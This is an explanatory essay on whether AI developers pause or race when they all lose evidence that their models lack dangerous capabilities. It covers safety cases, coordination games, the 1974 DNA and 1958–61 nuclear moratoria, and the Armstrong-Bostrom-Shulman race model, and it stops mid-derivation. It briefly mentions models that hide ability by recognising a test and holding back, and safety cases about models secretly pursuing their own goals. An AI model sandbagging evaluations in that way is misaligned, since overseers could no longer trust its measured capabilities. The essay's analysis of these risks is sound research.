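# Whether AI developers restrain themselves or race when all lose their inability arguments at once

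## What it means for AI developers to lose their inability arguments together

An inability argument is a claim that an AI model is safe because it cannot cause a given serious harm. For example, a model that knows too little biology to help anyone make a weapon needs no safeguard against doing so. Developers relied mainly on these arguments in the first years of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The arguments stop holding as developers make their models more capable. Because several developers build models of roughly equal strength, they may lose the same argument at nearly the same time, a situation referred to here as a synchronized loss.

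There are two competing views of what would follow. One is that the shared loss gives developers a common point at which to stop, because each can see that the others have reached it too. The other is that no developer gains by holding back first, because it would give up its position while its rivals' models remained as dangerous as before. Holding back here means slowing, pausing or not releasing a model for safety's sake, at some competitive disadvantage. Racing means developing or releasing as fast as possible, with less safety work than a developer would choose if it had no rivals. Much of the formal work on this choice is about states and applies only partly to companies.

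### Safety cases and inability arguments

An inability argument is part of a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The developer has the burden of proof, and the system is considered unsafe until the case is persuasive. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a case in which the developer claims that an AI model has a chance below one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more. Under that sketch, the developer would have to write a new case once better prompting or further training had used up an allowance for expected improvement.

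An inability argument is the simplest kind of argument for a safety case. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) compares the model to a robber who might steal a diamond. An inability argument says that the robber is an infant who cannot yet walk, so nobody needs to lock the door. This claim is strong because it has to hold even if the model runs on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. As of late 2024, developers relied primarily on inability arguments, according to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni and colleagues, 2024).

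The evidence for an inability argument comes from capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do a specific task. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work through an example for cyberattacks. The developer starts with the easiest route to serious harm, reasoning that a model which fails there is unlikely to manage anything harder. Suppose the developer worries that a model would let a technical amateur attack critical infrastructure as effectively as an apprentice in cybersecurity. Nobody can safely test that directly, so the developer picks proxy tasks, such as breaking into deliberately vulnerable software. It then runs the model on them, alone or alongside human users, and compares the results with what an apprentice achieves. If the model falls short, the developer concludes that it cannot raise an amateur to an apprentice's level.

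That conclusion follows only if the proxy tasks resemble the real tasks and the testers got the model's best performance out of it. Clymer and colleagues recommend training the model on human demonstrations of the task to check for hidden skill. They also recommend leaving a wide margin of safety, because users may later build software around the model that makes it more capable.

The theory connecting the test to the harm can also be wrong, so a model may lack the ability a developer tested for and still be able to do the damage. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The company reasoned that to do such harm, the model would have to understand its own situation and be as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and that it lacked the abilities it needed. In response, *Lessons from External Review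 of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives an example of severe harm that required no stealth. In 2012, a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

### How an inability argument fails

The plainest failure is saturation, where models score so high on a test that it no longer sets an upper limit on what they might be able to do. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a post by a researcher at the evaluation non-profit METR, describes this happening with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The model completed over 80% of the tasks in METR's main suite, which measures the length of tasks a model can finish by how long they take a person. METR's best estimate was that the model had a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task, but the upper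 end of the confidence interval was 60 hours. Anthropic's own tests for whether a model could do the job of an entry-level researcher were also saturated, so the company concluded that the model had not reached that level based on a survey of 16 of its staff, who said it had not.

Harder tests help only for a while. By the same post's estimate, having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist labour, and models might master the tasks before the suite was finished. Evaluators are also short of time. Some told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release instead of the weeks they used to get (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

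The other failure is a developer's statement that it "cannot rule out" a capability, a phrase that became common in 2025. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models that year with extra safeguards because testing had not excluded the possibility that they could help novices develop biological weapons. This falls far short of showing that the models could do so. Passing a test demonstrates an ability, but a model may fail because it was poorly prompted, or even because it recognised the test and held back. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concluded that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than a hundred contributors, including some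 from leading developers, holds that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a particular harmful capability.

A developer that loses its inability argument loses evidence that its model lacks dangerous capabilities, but the model may or may not have become dangerous. Two rivals that lose the argument in the same month may have models that pose quite different levels of danger.

The loss still has consequences under the developers' own rules. Most large developers have published policies that set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability that require stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) finds such thresholds in nine of twelve policies, and conditions for halting development in eight. A developer that reaches a threshold must strengthen its safeguards, and may have to halt only if they fall short. Without an inability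 argument, the developer needs a different one: that its safeguards would prevent the harm (control), that the model could do the harm but reliably will not (trustworthiness), or that credible AI advisers vouch for it (deference).

### One choice, two possible games

Game theory can make the disagreement about a synchronized loss precise. Suppose two developers, A and B, must each hold back or race without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are invented, and only their order affects which outcomes are stable. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

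If racing alone pays 3:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If racing alone pays 5:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. In the table where racing alone yields 3, if B holds back, A gets 4 by holding back too and 3 by racing, so A holds back. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing, so A races. The same is true for B. The table therefore has two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race, and the developers end up in the worse one only if each expects the other to race. This is a coordination problem, which game theorists also call a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

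If racing alone is instead worth 5, A does better by racing whether B holds back (5 against 4) or races (2 against 0). This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which the only equilibrium is for both to race, although both would prefer that neither did.

Trusting the other developers can give a developer reason to hold back in the stag hunt, but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*. If racing alone pays 3, as in the stag hunt, holding back gives A an expected payoff of 4*p*, and racing gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so A should hold back once *p* exceeds two-thirds. This demanding threshold rises with the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff were 3.9, A would need to be about 95% sure of B. If it were 5, as in the prisoner's dilemma, no value of *p* would be high enough. A public milestone that makes each developer more confident in the others could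 therefore solve the stag hunt, but it wouldn't solve the prisoner's dilemma unless it also changed the payoffs. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) make the related point in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that any adjustment which solves the prisoner's dilemma will also solve the stag hunt.

The tables also separate two rewards that are easy to confuse. The reward for reaching a capability first is part of the payoff for racing alone, which is the 3 or the 5. The reward for being first to hold back, perhaps in reputation or in goodwill from regulators, would raise the 0, which is the payoff for holding back while a rival races. If it raised the 0 above 2, a developer would hold back even against a rival that raced. The pessimistic view that a synchronized loss removes the reward for holding back first is a claim about the 0. A developer can keep the danger out of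 the world by withholding a dangerous model only while no rival has one just as capable.

The dispute is largely over which payoff table applies. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a contest between states for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is a trust dilemma, because the winner would risk war, loss of control over its own system and the collapse of its political order. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, at the research organisation RAND, use the opposite label in their title, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, get either result from a single model of two states, depending on how close the rivals are and how much they fear catastrophe. Treating the answer as dependent on such conditions seems most useful, but the model leaves open whether companies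 are in the same position as states. A company's owners would collect much of the profit from racing and bear only a small fraction of the harm from a global disaster, which raises the payoff from racing alone.

### Four changes in one event

When AI developers all lose their inability arguments at once, the effect is hard to assess because four things change together. The rivals are roughly level in capability, this is publicly known, the danger is greater, and no accepted safety argument is ready to replace the inability arguments. These changes do not necessarily all encourage restraint or all encourage racing, and some encourage both.

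Being level with rivals mostly pushes developers to race. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, developers are most tempted to cut corners for speed when they are nearly level, while a clear frontrunner can sometimes pause. Yet level rivals can also agree to pause most easily, since a joint pause leaves none of them behind. Once several developers have the same capability, none can gain by reaching it first, though they can still gain by being first to the next one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts publicly downloadable models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, so if only the leaders paused, others might catch up in less than a year.

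Publicity affects *p* but not the payoffs. If the loss of the inability arguments is common knowledge (everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on), it may serve as a focal point, an outcome the parties expect each other to choose because it stands out. But a developer that thought it was beaten also learns from the same news that it is still in the race.

Greater danger can make restraint better for developers collectively while each still has reason to race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which unsafe development scores more than safe development in every round. With no risk of disaster, two unsafe players also do better than two safe ones over the whole race, 68 points against 59. If unsafe play carries a risk of losing everything, mutual safety scores more on average once that risk passes 9/68, or about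 13%. But at that level each player is still tempted to play unsafe in every round, so the danger has created a social dilemma where there was none before. The risk would have to rise further to remove that temptation.

The outcome also depends on who a catastrophe would harm. In that game, it harms only the player who takes the risk. A catastrophe that struck everyone would also hurt the developer that held back, lowering its payoff of 0 along with the payoffs from racing. Roussel and colleagues count catastrophe as a cost to all and still find that a high enough cost makes a mutual pause stable. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise suggests that cumulative risks to everyone could create conditions for cooperation.

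Losing the inability arguments matters so much because developers have no accepted control argument to replace them for very capable systems. If they had one, each could cite it and carry on with little more than a change of paperwork. Buhl and colleagues conceded in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of models with much more dangerous capabilities. In July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still reported that established evaluation methods could not provide high-confidence assurance about a model's worst-case risks. This strengthens the reason to stop, since a developer that goes on cannot give a good explanation of why its model is safe. It also makes stopping harder, because developers that pause until a safety argument is ready cannot say how long they will wait or what evidence would let them start again, and each has to wonder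 whether its rivals will wait too.

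## The case for restraint: a public milestone as a point on which to coordinate

Developers in a coordination problem already prefer mutual restraint, and each races only because it expects the others to race. The optimistic view is that if they all lose their inability arguments at once, a public milestone may change that expectation without a treaty, and perhaps without any discussion between them.

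In the table where the payoff for racing alone is 3, A should hold back only if *p*, its confidence that B will do the same, exceeds two-thirds. Suppose A gives B a 30% chance of holding back in ordinary times, so A races. Both then lose their inability arguments in public, and A thinks there is a chance *q* that B will take this as the signal to hold back. If B does not, A still gives it a 30% chance of holding back. A's confidence in B is now *q* + 0.3(1 − *q*), which passes two-thirds once *q* reaches about 52%, so A only has to think the milestone slightly more likely to work than to fail. B makes the same calculation about A, so a rise or fall in either developer's confidence can cause the same change in the other's.

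Greater confidence that B will hold back gives A no reason to do the same in the prisoner's dilemma, where racing alone has a payoff of 5 and A does better by racing whatever B does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes this second payoff table to advocates of racing and rejects it, partly because one side's racing makes the other side more likely to race. A cannot influence B if they choose only once and at the same time, but real developers choose repeatedly and watch each other. The rest of the case for restraint assumes that the coordination table is the right one, or that the danger has changed the payoffs to match it.

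### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people coordinate when they cannot talk. According to the American Economic Association, he asked students when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York, and many chose noon under the clock at Grand Central Station. They chose it because they expected others to choose it, not because it has any special merit as a meeting place.

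Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, also tried games in which the players' interests partly conflicted. In one, two players each chose heads or tails. If both chose heads, the first player won $3 and the second $2. If both chose tails, the prizes were reversed, and if they differed, neither won anything. Sixteen of the 22 people in the first role chose heads, as did 15 of the 22 in the second, so most people in the second role settled for the smaller prize in order to match. The samples were small and informal, but they suggest that a focal point can work even when it favours one side. This matters for AI developers because a pause at any given milestone will suit some of them better than others.

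Another of Schelling's games involved a man who had lost $16 and the person who found it. Each had to write down a claim, and both would get nothing if the claims totaled more than $16. A mediator with no power over either of them suggested $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder, and all 15 players claimed their suggested share. Schelling thought fact-finding reports settle disputes in a similar way, more by putting a specific proposal in front of everyone than by establishing facts.

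Several developers can no longer rule out that their models could help novices make biological weapons. By this reasoning, that milestone is a reason to expect a halt only if someone has already linked it to halting. Developers that interpret the news through their own policies, which call for stronger safeguards before any halt, could instead coordinate on adding safeguards and continuing development.

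### Why it matters that everyone knows that everyone knows

A focal point works only if each party expects the others to have noticed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates this with a group of diners at a barbecue, two of whom have sauce on their faces. Each of the two can see the other's face but not her own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and says he will ring a bell repeatedly until everyone is clean. At the first ring neither moves. Each then reasons that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen no messy faces and reached for a napkin at once, so at the second ring both wipe their faces. Both already knew that someone was messy, but until the cook spoke neither could be sure that the other knew it.

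No one can think through an endless chain of "she knows that I know", but the philosopher David Lewis argued in *Convention* (1969) that a group can have common knowledge without doing so. On his account, a public event is enough if everyone has reason to believe that it happened, the event itself gives everyone reason to believe that the others believe this too, and everyone draws the same conclusion from it and expects the others to do so. A joint statement by several developers that they had lost an inability argument would easily meet the first two conditions, but the third is harder to meet. If developer A reads "cannot rule out" in the statement as a warning and suspects that developer B reads it as a formality, they have common knowledge of the statement but not of the danger.

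The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky raises a more general doubt when he claims that there is "no fire alarm" for artificial general intelligence. Grace (2021) interprets this to mean that no development in AI will ever make it common knowledge that alarm is socially acceptable. Developers have an easier task than the one Yudkowsky describes, because only a handful of companies, rather than the whole world, would need to share this knowledge. They would still need a clear signal, and experiments on uncertain thresholds give reason to doubt that an unclear one would be enough.

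### The electronic mail game

Private assurances between developers may not substitute for a public event. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) gives an example in which no number of messages is enough. The following version adapts it to AI.

Suppose only A can tell whether AI models have crossed a dangerous threshold. If they have, the payoffs are those in the coordination table. There is a 10% chance that they have not, in which case racing alone has a payoff of 5 and both developers do best by racing. When A discovers that models have crossed the threshold, its computer sends B a message, B's computer automatically confirms receipt, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, so the exchange eventually stops.

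1. If models have not crossed the threshold, A knows this and races.
2. Suppose B hears nothing. Either models have not crossed the threshold (10%) or A's message got lost (0.9%). B is therefore about 92% sure that there was no crossing and that A is racing, so B races.
3. Suppose A sends its message and hears nothing back. Either the message got lost (1%) or B's confirmation did (0.99%). There is thus a 50.3% chance that B heard nothing and is racing. A needs to be two-thirds sure that B will hold back, and it is less than half sure, so A races.
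4. Suppose B confirms A's message and hears nothing more. It is slightly more likely that B's confirmation got lost than that A's reply did. If the confirmation got lost, A is racing, by step 3. So B races too.

The same argument applies after 20 messages or 20,000. Even if both developers know that models have crossed the threshold, know that the other knows, and so on for thousands of levels, they will still race.

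Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, argue that the confirmations cause the problem. In their version, two generals must attack together, and they do much better with a single message and no reply. The same is true of the developers. If B's computer never sends confirmations, A learns nothing from silence and remains 99% sure that its message arrived. Once B has the message, it knows that A sent it. Each is well over two-thirds sure of the other, so both can hold back. With confirmations, a developer that doesn't get an expected reply cannot be sure what the other has heard.

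The developers therefore need only common *p*-belief, not perfect common knowledge. Common *p*-belief means that everyone thinks the fact is at least *p* likely, everyone thinks it at least *p* likely that everyone thinks so, and so on. For the coordination table, a *p* comfortably above two-thirds would be enough. A public announcement is good at producing common *p*-belief because it reaches everyone at once, and nobody has to wait for confirmation that the others received it.

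Real people would probably do better than Rubinstein's players. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Rubinstein found his result counterintuitive, since most of us would expect two people to coordinate after a couple of messages. It also cites the philosopher Harvey Lederman's argument that the paradox depends on the players having common knowledge that they are all perfectly rational, which real people lack. And two chief executives can telephone each other. So although the electronic mail game shows a surprising way for private assurances to fail, it doesn't show that they usually will.

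Private talks become less dependable when there are more than two developers. Morris (2000), in *Faulty Communication*, found that Rubinstein's conclusion can still hold in larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all together. A model by the economist Michael Chwe, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows why it matters who talks to whom. Suppose there are four developers, each willing to pause if at least three of the four do. If they talk only in pairs around a square, each learns that its two neighbours are willing, so each knows of three willing developers, counting itself, but nobody pauses. Developer 1 knows that 2 and 4 are willing, but 2 has never spoken to 4. As far as 1 knows, 3 may have told 2 that it will never pause, in which case 2 would know of only two willing developers and would not pause either. If 1, 2 and 3 all talk to one another, those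 three can pause together.

Having more rivals also makes it harder for A to be confident enough to hold back. If A has four rivals, gains from restraint only if all four hold back, and regards their decisions as independent, it must be about 90% sure that each will hold back to be two-thirds sure that all will. A public milestone, unlike separate assurances, can link these decisions. If all four rivals respond to the milestone, they are likely to decide the same way, and if they were certain to do so, A would need to be only two-thirds sure of each.

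### Fixed dates and simple rules

Timing can also defeat coordination. In another example from Morris and Shin, one general sends the other a message that is certain to arrive, either instantly or after a short delay, but their clocks are not synchronized. Each loses heavily for every moment that he attacks alone. The sender waits a little longer in case the message was slow, the receiver waits for the sender, and neither attacks. Developers with the payoffs in the coordination table would have the same difficulty, because a developer that thinks it only 50% likely that its rival has already stopped does better to keep racing. An agreement to stop "once the news has sunk in" would therefore be fragile, and an agreement to stop on a calendar date would be sturdier.

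Morris and Shin also find that coordination becomes much harder when the parties can choose from a continuous range of actions. Two friends want to meet somewhere along a street with an open-air bar at one end and a restaurant at the other. They prefer the bar in dry weather and the restaurant in wet. One friend can see the weather, and the other has a forecast that is 99% accurate. Each shifts slightly towards where the other would go if the forecast were wrong, and each then adjusts to the other's shift. Each adjustment shrinks the gap between their dry-weather and wet-weather meeting places by 2%, until they meet at the same spot whatever the weather.

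This result is stylised, but it counts in favour of stopping over pacing, which means advancing capability no faster than safety work advances. Under pacing, developers must match their speed to the evidence, and slightly different readings of that evidence could gradually undermine the arrangement. If the choice is only between stopping and continuing, developers can still coordinate despite some disagreement about the facts.

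### Racing is also an equilibrium

The most damaging objection to this argument is that developers are already coordinating on racing. Schelling found that people tend to keep existing arrangements. He gave one player a sheet marked with an X and the other a blank sheet, and let each change their own. They won prizes only if exactly one sheet ended up with an X, and its holder got the larger prize. Of the 22 people who started with the X, 18 left it alone, and 14 of the 19 with blank sheets left theirs blank. Schelling thought this was because the status quo is more obvious than change. If each AI developer has released a stronger model every few months for years, the obvious forecast is that it will release another.

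An even split was an obvious answer to Schelling's lost-money problem, but players chose the mediator's explicit proposal, which everyone had heard. A respected body could similarly give developers an alternative to business as usual by proposing a definite halt at a definite milestone, and some developers have said that they would pause if others did. But Schelling's players faced the same risk of winning nothing whichever option they chose. A developer that holds back alone gets 0, while one that races alone gets 3, so racing is safer for a developer unsure of its rival.

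Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, worked out what this difference in risk implies when the players are slightly unsure of the payoffs. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, explain the result with two people deciding whether to invest. Staying out pays 0. Investing pays θ if the other invests too, and θ − 1 if not. If θ lies between 0 and 1 and both know it exactly, there are two equilibria, one in which both invest and one in which both stay out.

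Suppose that each person sees θ with a small private error. Someone whose estimate is below 0 stays out whatever the other does. Someone whose estimate is just above 0 thinks there is about a 50% chance that the other's estimate is lower than their own, so they expect to lose by investing and stay out too. This extends the range in which people stay out, and the argument repeats from the new upper end of that range until it reaches ½. The same reasoning works downwards from estimates above 1, where people always invest, and also stops at ½. Each person therefore invests if their estimate is above ½ and stays out if it is below, however small the errors.

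The coordination table is the same game in different units. If A holds back instead of racing, it gains 1 when B holds back and loses 2 when B races. Dividing by three gives ⅓ and −⅔, so θ is ⅓. Because θ is below ½, both developers race. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a quicker method, which is to ask what a player would do with no idea of the other's choice. At *p* = ½, the expected payoff is 2 for holding back and 2.5 for racing, so the player races.

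The payoff table that seemed to support the optimistic view favours racing once the payoffs are slightly uncertain. Katzke and Futerman argue that cooperation in a trust dilemma is "strategically sound" as well as preferable. That is true for a party sufficiently sure that its rival will cooperate, but the existence of a good equilibrium is weak evidence that anyone will reach it.

Greater danger can reverse the prediction. Suppose that racing by either developer lowers both developers' payoffs by *c* because it risks a catastrophe that would hit everyone. The payoff from mutual restraint is still 4, but racing alone now yields 3 − *c*, mutual racing 2 − *c* and holding back alone −*c*. The probability of B's restraint that A needs to justify holding back falls from 2/3 to 2/(3 + *c*). Once *c* exceeds 1, this threshold is below one-half, so holding back is the better choice even for a developer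 that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or hold back. Learning that models have become dangerous may therefore encourage restraint more than learning that everyone else knows it too.

### What public evidence changes

Carlsson and van Damme's prediction depends on the players relying mainly on private estimates. Morris and Shin add a public signal, *y*, which everyone sees. Each player combines it with private evidence to form an overall estimate of θ, and invests if that estimate is above a cutoff κ, which satisfies

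κ = Φ(√γ (κ − *y*))

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and γ rises with the precision of the public evidence relative to the private evidence. When γ is close to zero, the cutoff is about ½, as before. At γ = 5, a public signal of ⅓ raises the cutoff to about 0.9, while a signal of ⅔ lowers it to about 0.1. In the case of developers, a discouraging public signal would lead them to race even if their own evidence made restraint look quite attractive, and an encouraging one would lead them to hold back even if their own evidence made restraint look unattractive. The public signal has this much influence because each player uses it to predict what the others will do as well as to estimate the payoffs.

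Some indirect evidence suggests that people value publicity for this reason. Morris and Shin describe a study by Chwe of advertising during the Super Bowl, the American football final, where advertisers pay more per viewer than they do for smaller audiences. Chwe found that the premium came from sellers of products that people want partly because others have them, such as a new type of computer.

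If γ exceeds 2π (about 6.3), some values of the public signal allow more than one cutoff, and both racing and restraint are again possible equilibria. A sufficiently precise milestone could therefore mean that racing is no longer the only predicted outcome, but it would not ensure restraint. Which equilibrium developers reached would again depend on what each expected the others to do, and so on precedent, the status quo and any explicit proposal.

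### Two moratoria

At least one public proposal has led researchers across a whole field to pause some of their work. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One worry was that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape from a laboratory. The letter also called for an international meeting to decide what should happen next. Researchers seem to have complied almost everywhere. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that required stricter containment for riskier experiments.

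The letter had the features that, on Schelling's account, help people coordinate. It was public, it made a simple and specific request, and its signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, pioneers of the technique who were among the people best placed to race. But scientists had little to gain by defying it. One who did might have published a few months early, at some risk to their reputation and to their grants, which came largely from public agencies. The biotechnology industry barely existed, and Boyer did not co-found Genentech until 1976. The scientists also had a way to resume the work after the pause, because they knew how to build secure laboratories and breed weakened bacteria. AI developers have far more money at stake and no accepted safety argument to replace the ones they have lost.

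The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61 involved much fiercer rivals. Experts from both sides concluded in Geneva that a network of monitoring posts could detect most tests. President Eisenhower then offered, in August 1958, to suspend American testing for a year from 31 October, the day treaty talks were to open. The United States and the Soviet Union hurried through more tests before the deadline, and the Soviet Union carried out two more just after it. Then the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped, without a treaty. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, but it did not test again for more than 20 months. Each side apparently refrained because the other did, much as the coordination table predicts.

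The moratorium ended on 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union began a large series of tests that it had evidently prepared while the talks went on. It had promised not to resume unless the Western powers did, and it justified resuming by citing tests by France, which had never joined the moratorium and had exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The United States resumed two weeks after the Soviet Union. A shared date had helped the three governments stop, but it did not keep the Soviet Union from testing once tension over Berlin had made testing more attractive. Other countries could at least detect a large atmospheric explosion, whereas a developer that kept training a stronger model during a pause might give its rivals no sign until it released the model. A developer that had never agreed to pause could also give the others a justification for resuming, as France gave the Soviet Union.

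## The case for racing: the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

On the pessimistic view, a developer that stops on its own after its rivals have caught up loses customers, revenue and researchers, but the public faces much the same danger as before.

Anthropic now bases part of its policy on this argument. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the previous version committed the company to keeping the risk from its models acceptably low whatever its rivals did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, reasoning that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark add that a lone pause would change which company was in front without creating the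 wider deliberation that is missing. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, agrees that a single lab would accomplish little by pausing, but suggests that frontier developers as a group might responsibly stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that American labs and policymakers also worry that slowing down alone would cede the frontier to China.

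Anthropic's policy still contains two promises to delay, but both depend on its rivals. They cover models that could replace the company's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that the model is safe. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level can make strong safety arguments and it cannot. Neither promise would apply in a synchronized loss where the rivals are level and none has a strong argument. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not commit to it.

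### Greenblatt's argument against stopping alone

In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) argues that the more responsible companies probably should not stop alone, even if they cannot show that their models are safe. He considers AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all remote work, and asks whether a company could make a thorough case that such AI had less than about a 0.25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe over its lifetime. He thought the companies had less than a 20% chance of making that case if the AI arrived within four years. They would have to protect their models from the most capable state hackers and show that a model either was not secretly pursuing its own goals or could not do serious damage if it were.

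A company that insisted on such a case might have to pause for many years, and Greenblatt thinks it would then stop being a frontier developer. If it carried on, it could use its powerful models to reduce the risks from other developers, even though it could not prove those models safe. Greenblatt therefore thinks a company notably more responsible than its rivals would often make the world more dangerous by pausing.

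This argument works only for a company that really is more responsible than its rivals, and most companies probably believe they are. Greenblatt himself expects the leaders of less responsible companies to reason similarly. If every company reasons this way, all of them will race, including those whose withdrawal would have made the world safer.

The level of danger also matters. Greenblatt predicted that companies would probably continue if they thought they were imposing a 5% existential risk each year. If their leaders put the risk above 50%, he thought some would pause and focus on warning the public.

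Greenblatt argues only against stopping alone, which is no reason to reject a joint halt. In January 2025, he thought that strong coordination between companies could be very useful but was unlikely, partly because almost none of them publicly expressed much interest in it. By September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) was reporting that AI executives and researchers wanted governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field.

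### How the model works

The best-known formal version of the pessimistic view predates all of these statements. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how teams that all want to avoid a disaster can still make one likely.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability *c*, its skill at building AI. Capabilities are random and independent, and every value from 0 to μ is equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. A team that is 0.2 less capable than its rival can therefore match its rival's score by choosing a safety level 0.2 lower.

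The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Only the winner's safety matters, because the race ends when the first AI is built. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins and that team's AI succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. At *e* = 0, a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 0.4 means that a team regards a rival's success as 40% as bad as a disaster (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*).

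Enmity need not involve hostility. Suppose a developer values winning at 10, a rival's safe victory at 4 and a disaster at −10. A rival's safe victory is 6 worse for it than winning and a disaster is 20 worse, so *e* is 6/20, or 0.3. A larger prize for the winner increases *e*, and a worse disaster reduces it. If the developer valued a disaster at −50, *e* would be 6/60, or 0.1.

The value of μ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Giving up all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 10, that gain is small compared with the typical differences in skill between teams. If μ is 0.5, the least skilled team can give up all precautions and beat a fully cautious rival of the highest skill.

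A team that lowers its safety slightly becomes more likely to win, but its victory would be more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues work out the Nash equilibrium when teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

In the first case, the teams do not know even their own capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

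As the teams have the same information, they all choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, the effect on its score is the same as a gain of ε in capability. Because capabilities are spread evenly over a range of length μ, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, however many teams there are. Winning is worth *s* and letting a rival win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so each extra victory gains the team *es*. The expected benefit is therefore ε*es*/μ.

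The cost arises when the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/*n*. Its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε, so the expected cost is ε/*n*. Setting the benefit equal to the cost gives

*s* = μ/(*en*)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, the formula gives *s* = 1, so there is no risk of disaster. With five teams it gives 0.4, and the risk is 60%. In a crowded race each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own victory dangerous.

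### When each team knows only its own capability

A team that knows its capability *x* can base its safety on it, so *s* becomes a function *s*(*x*). More capable teams choose more safety but still finish with higher scores, so a team wins if all *n* − 1 rivals are less capable. The probability of this is (*x*/μ)ⁿ⁻¹.

By cutting its safety by ε, the team can also beat some rivals that are slightly more capable. They spend part of their extra capability on safety, so their scores are closer to the team's score than their capabilities are to its capability. If *s*′(*x*) is the rate at which safety rises with capability, the team can now beat rivals that are up to ε/(1 − *s*′(*x*)) more capable than itself. Balancing the benefit of these extra victories against the added danger in the races it would have won anyway gives

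*es*(*x*)(*n* − 1)/(1 − *s*′(*x*)) = *x*

which has the solution

*s*(*x*) = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1)

again with a maximum of 1. The weakest teams take the largest risks because they have little chance of winning without them. A weak team wins only if all the others are weaker still, however, so the most reckless teams seldom build the AI.

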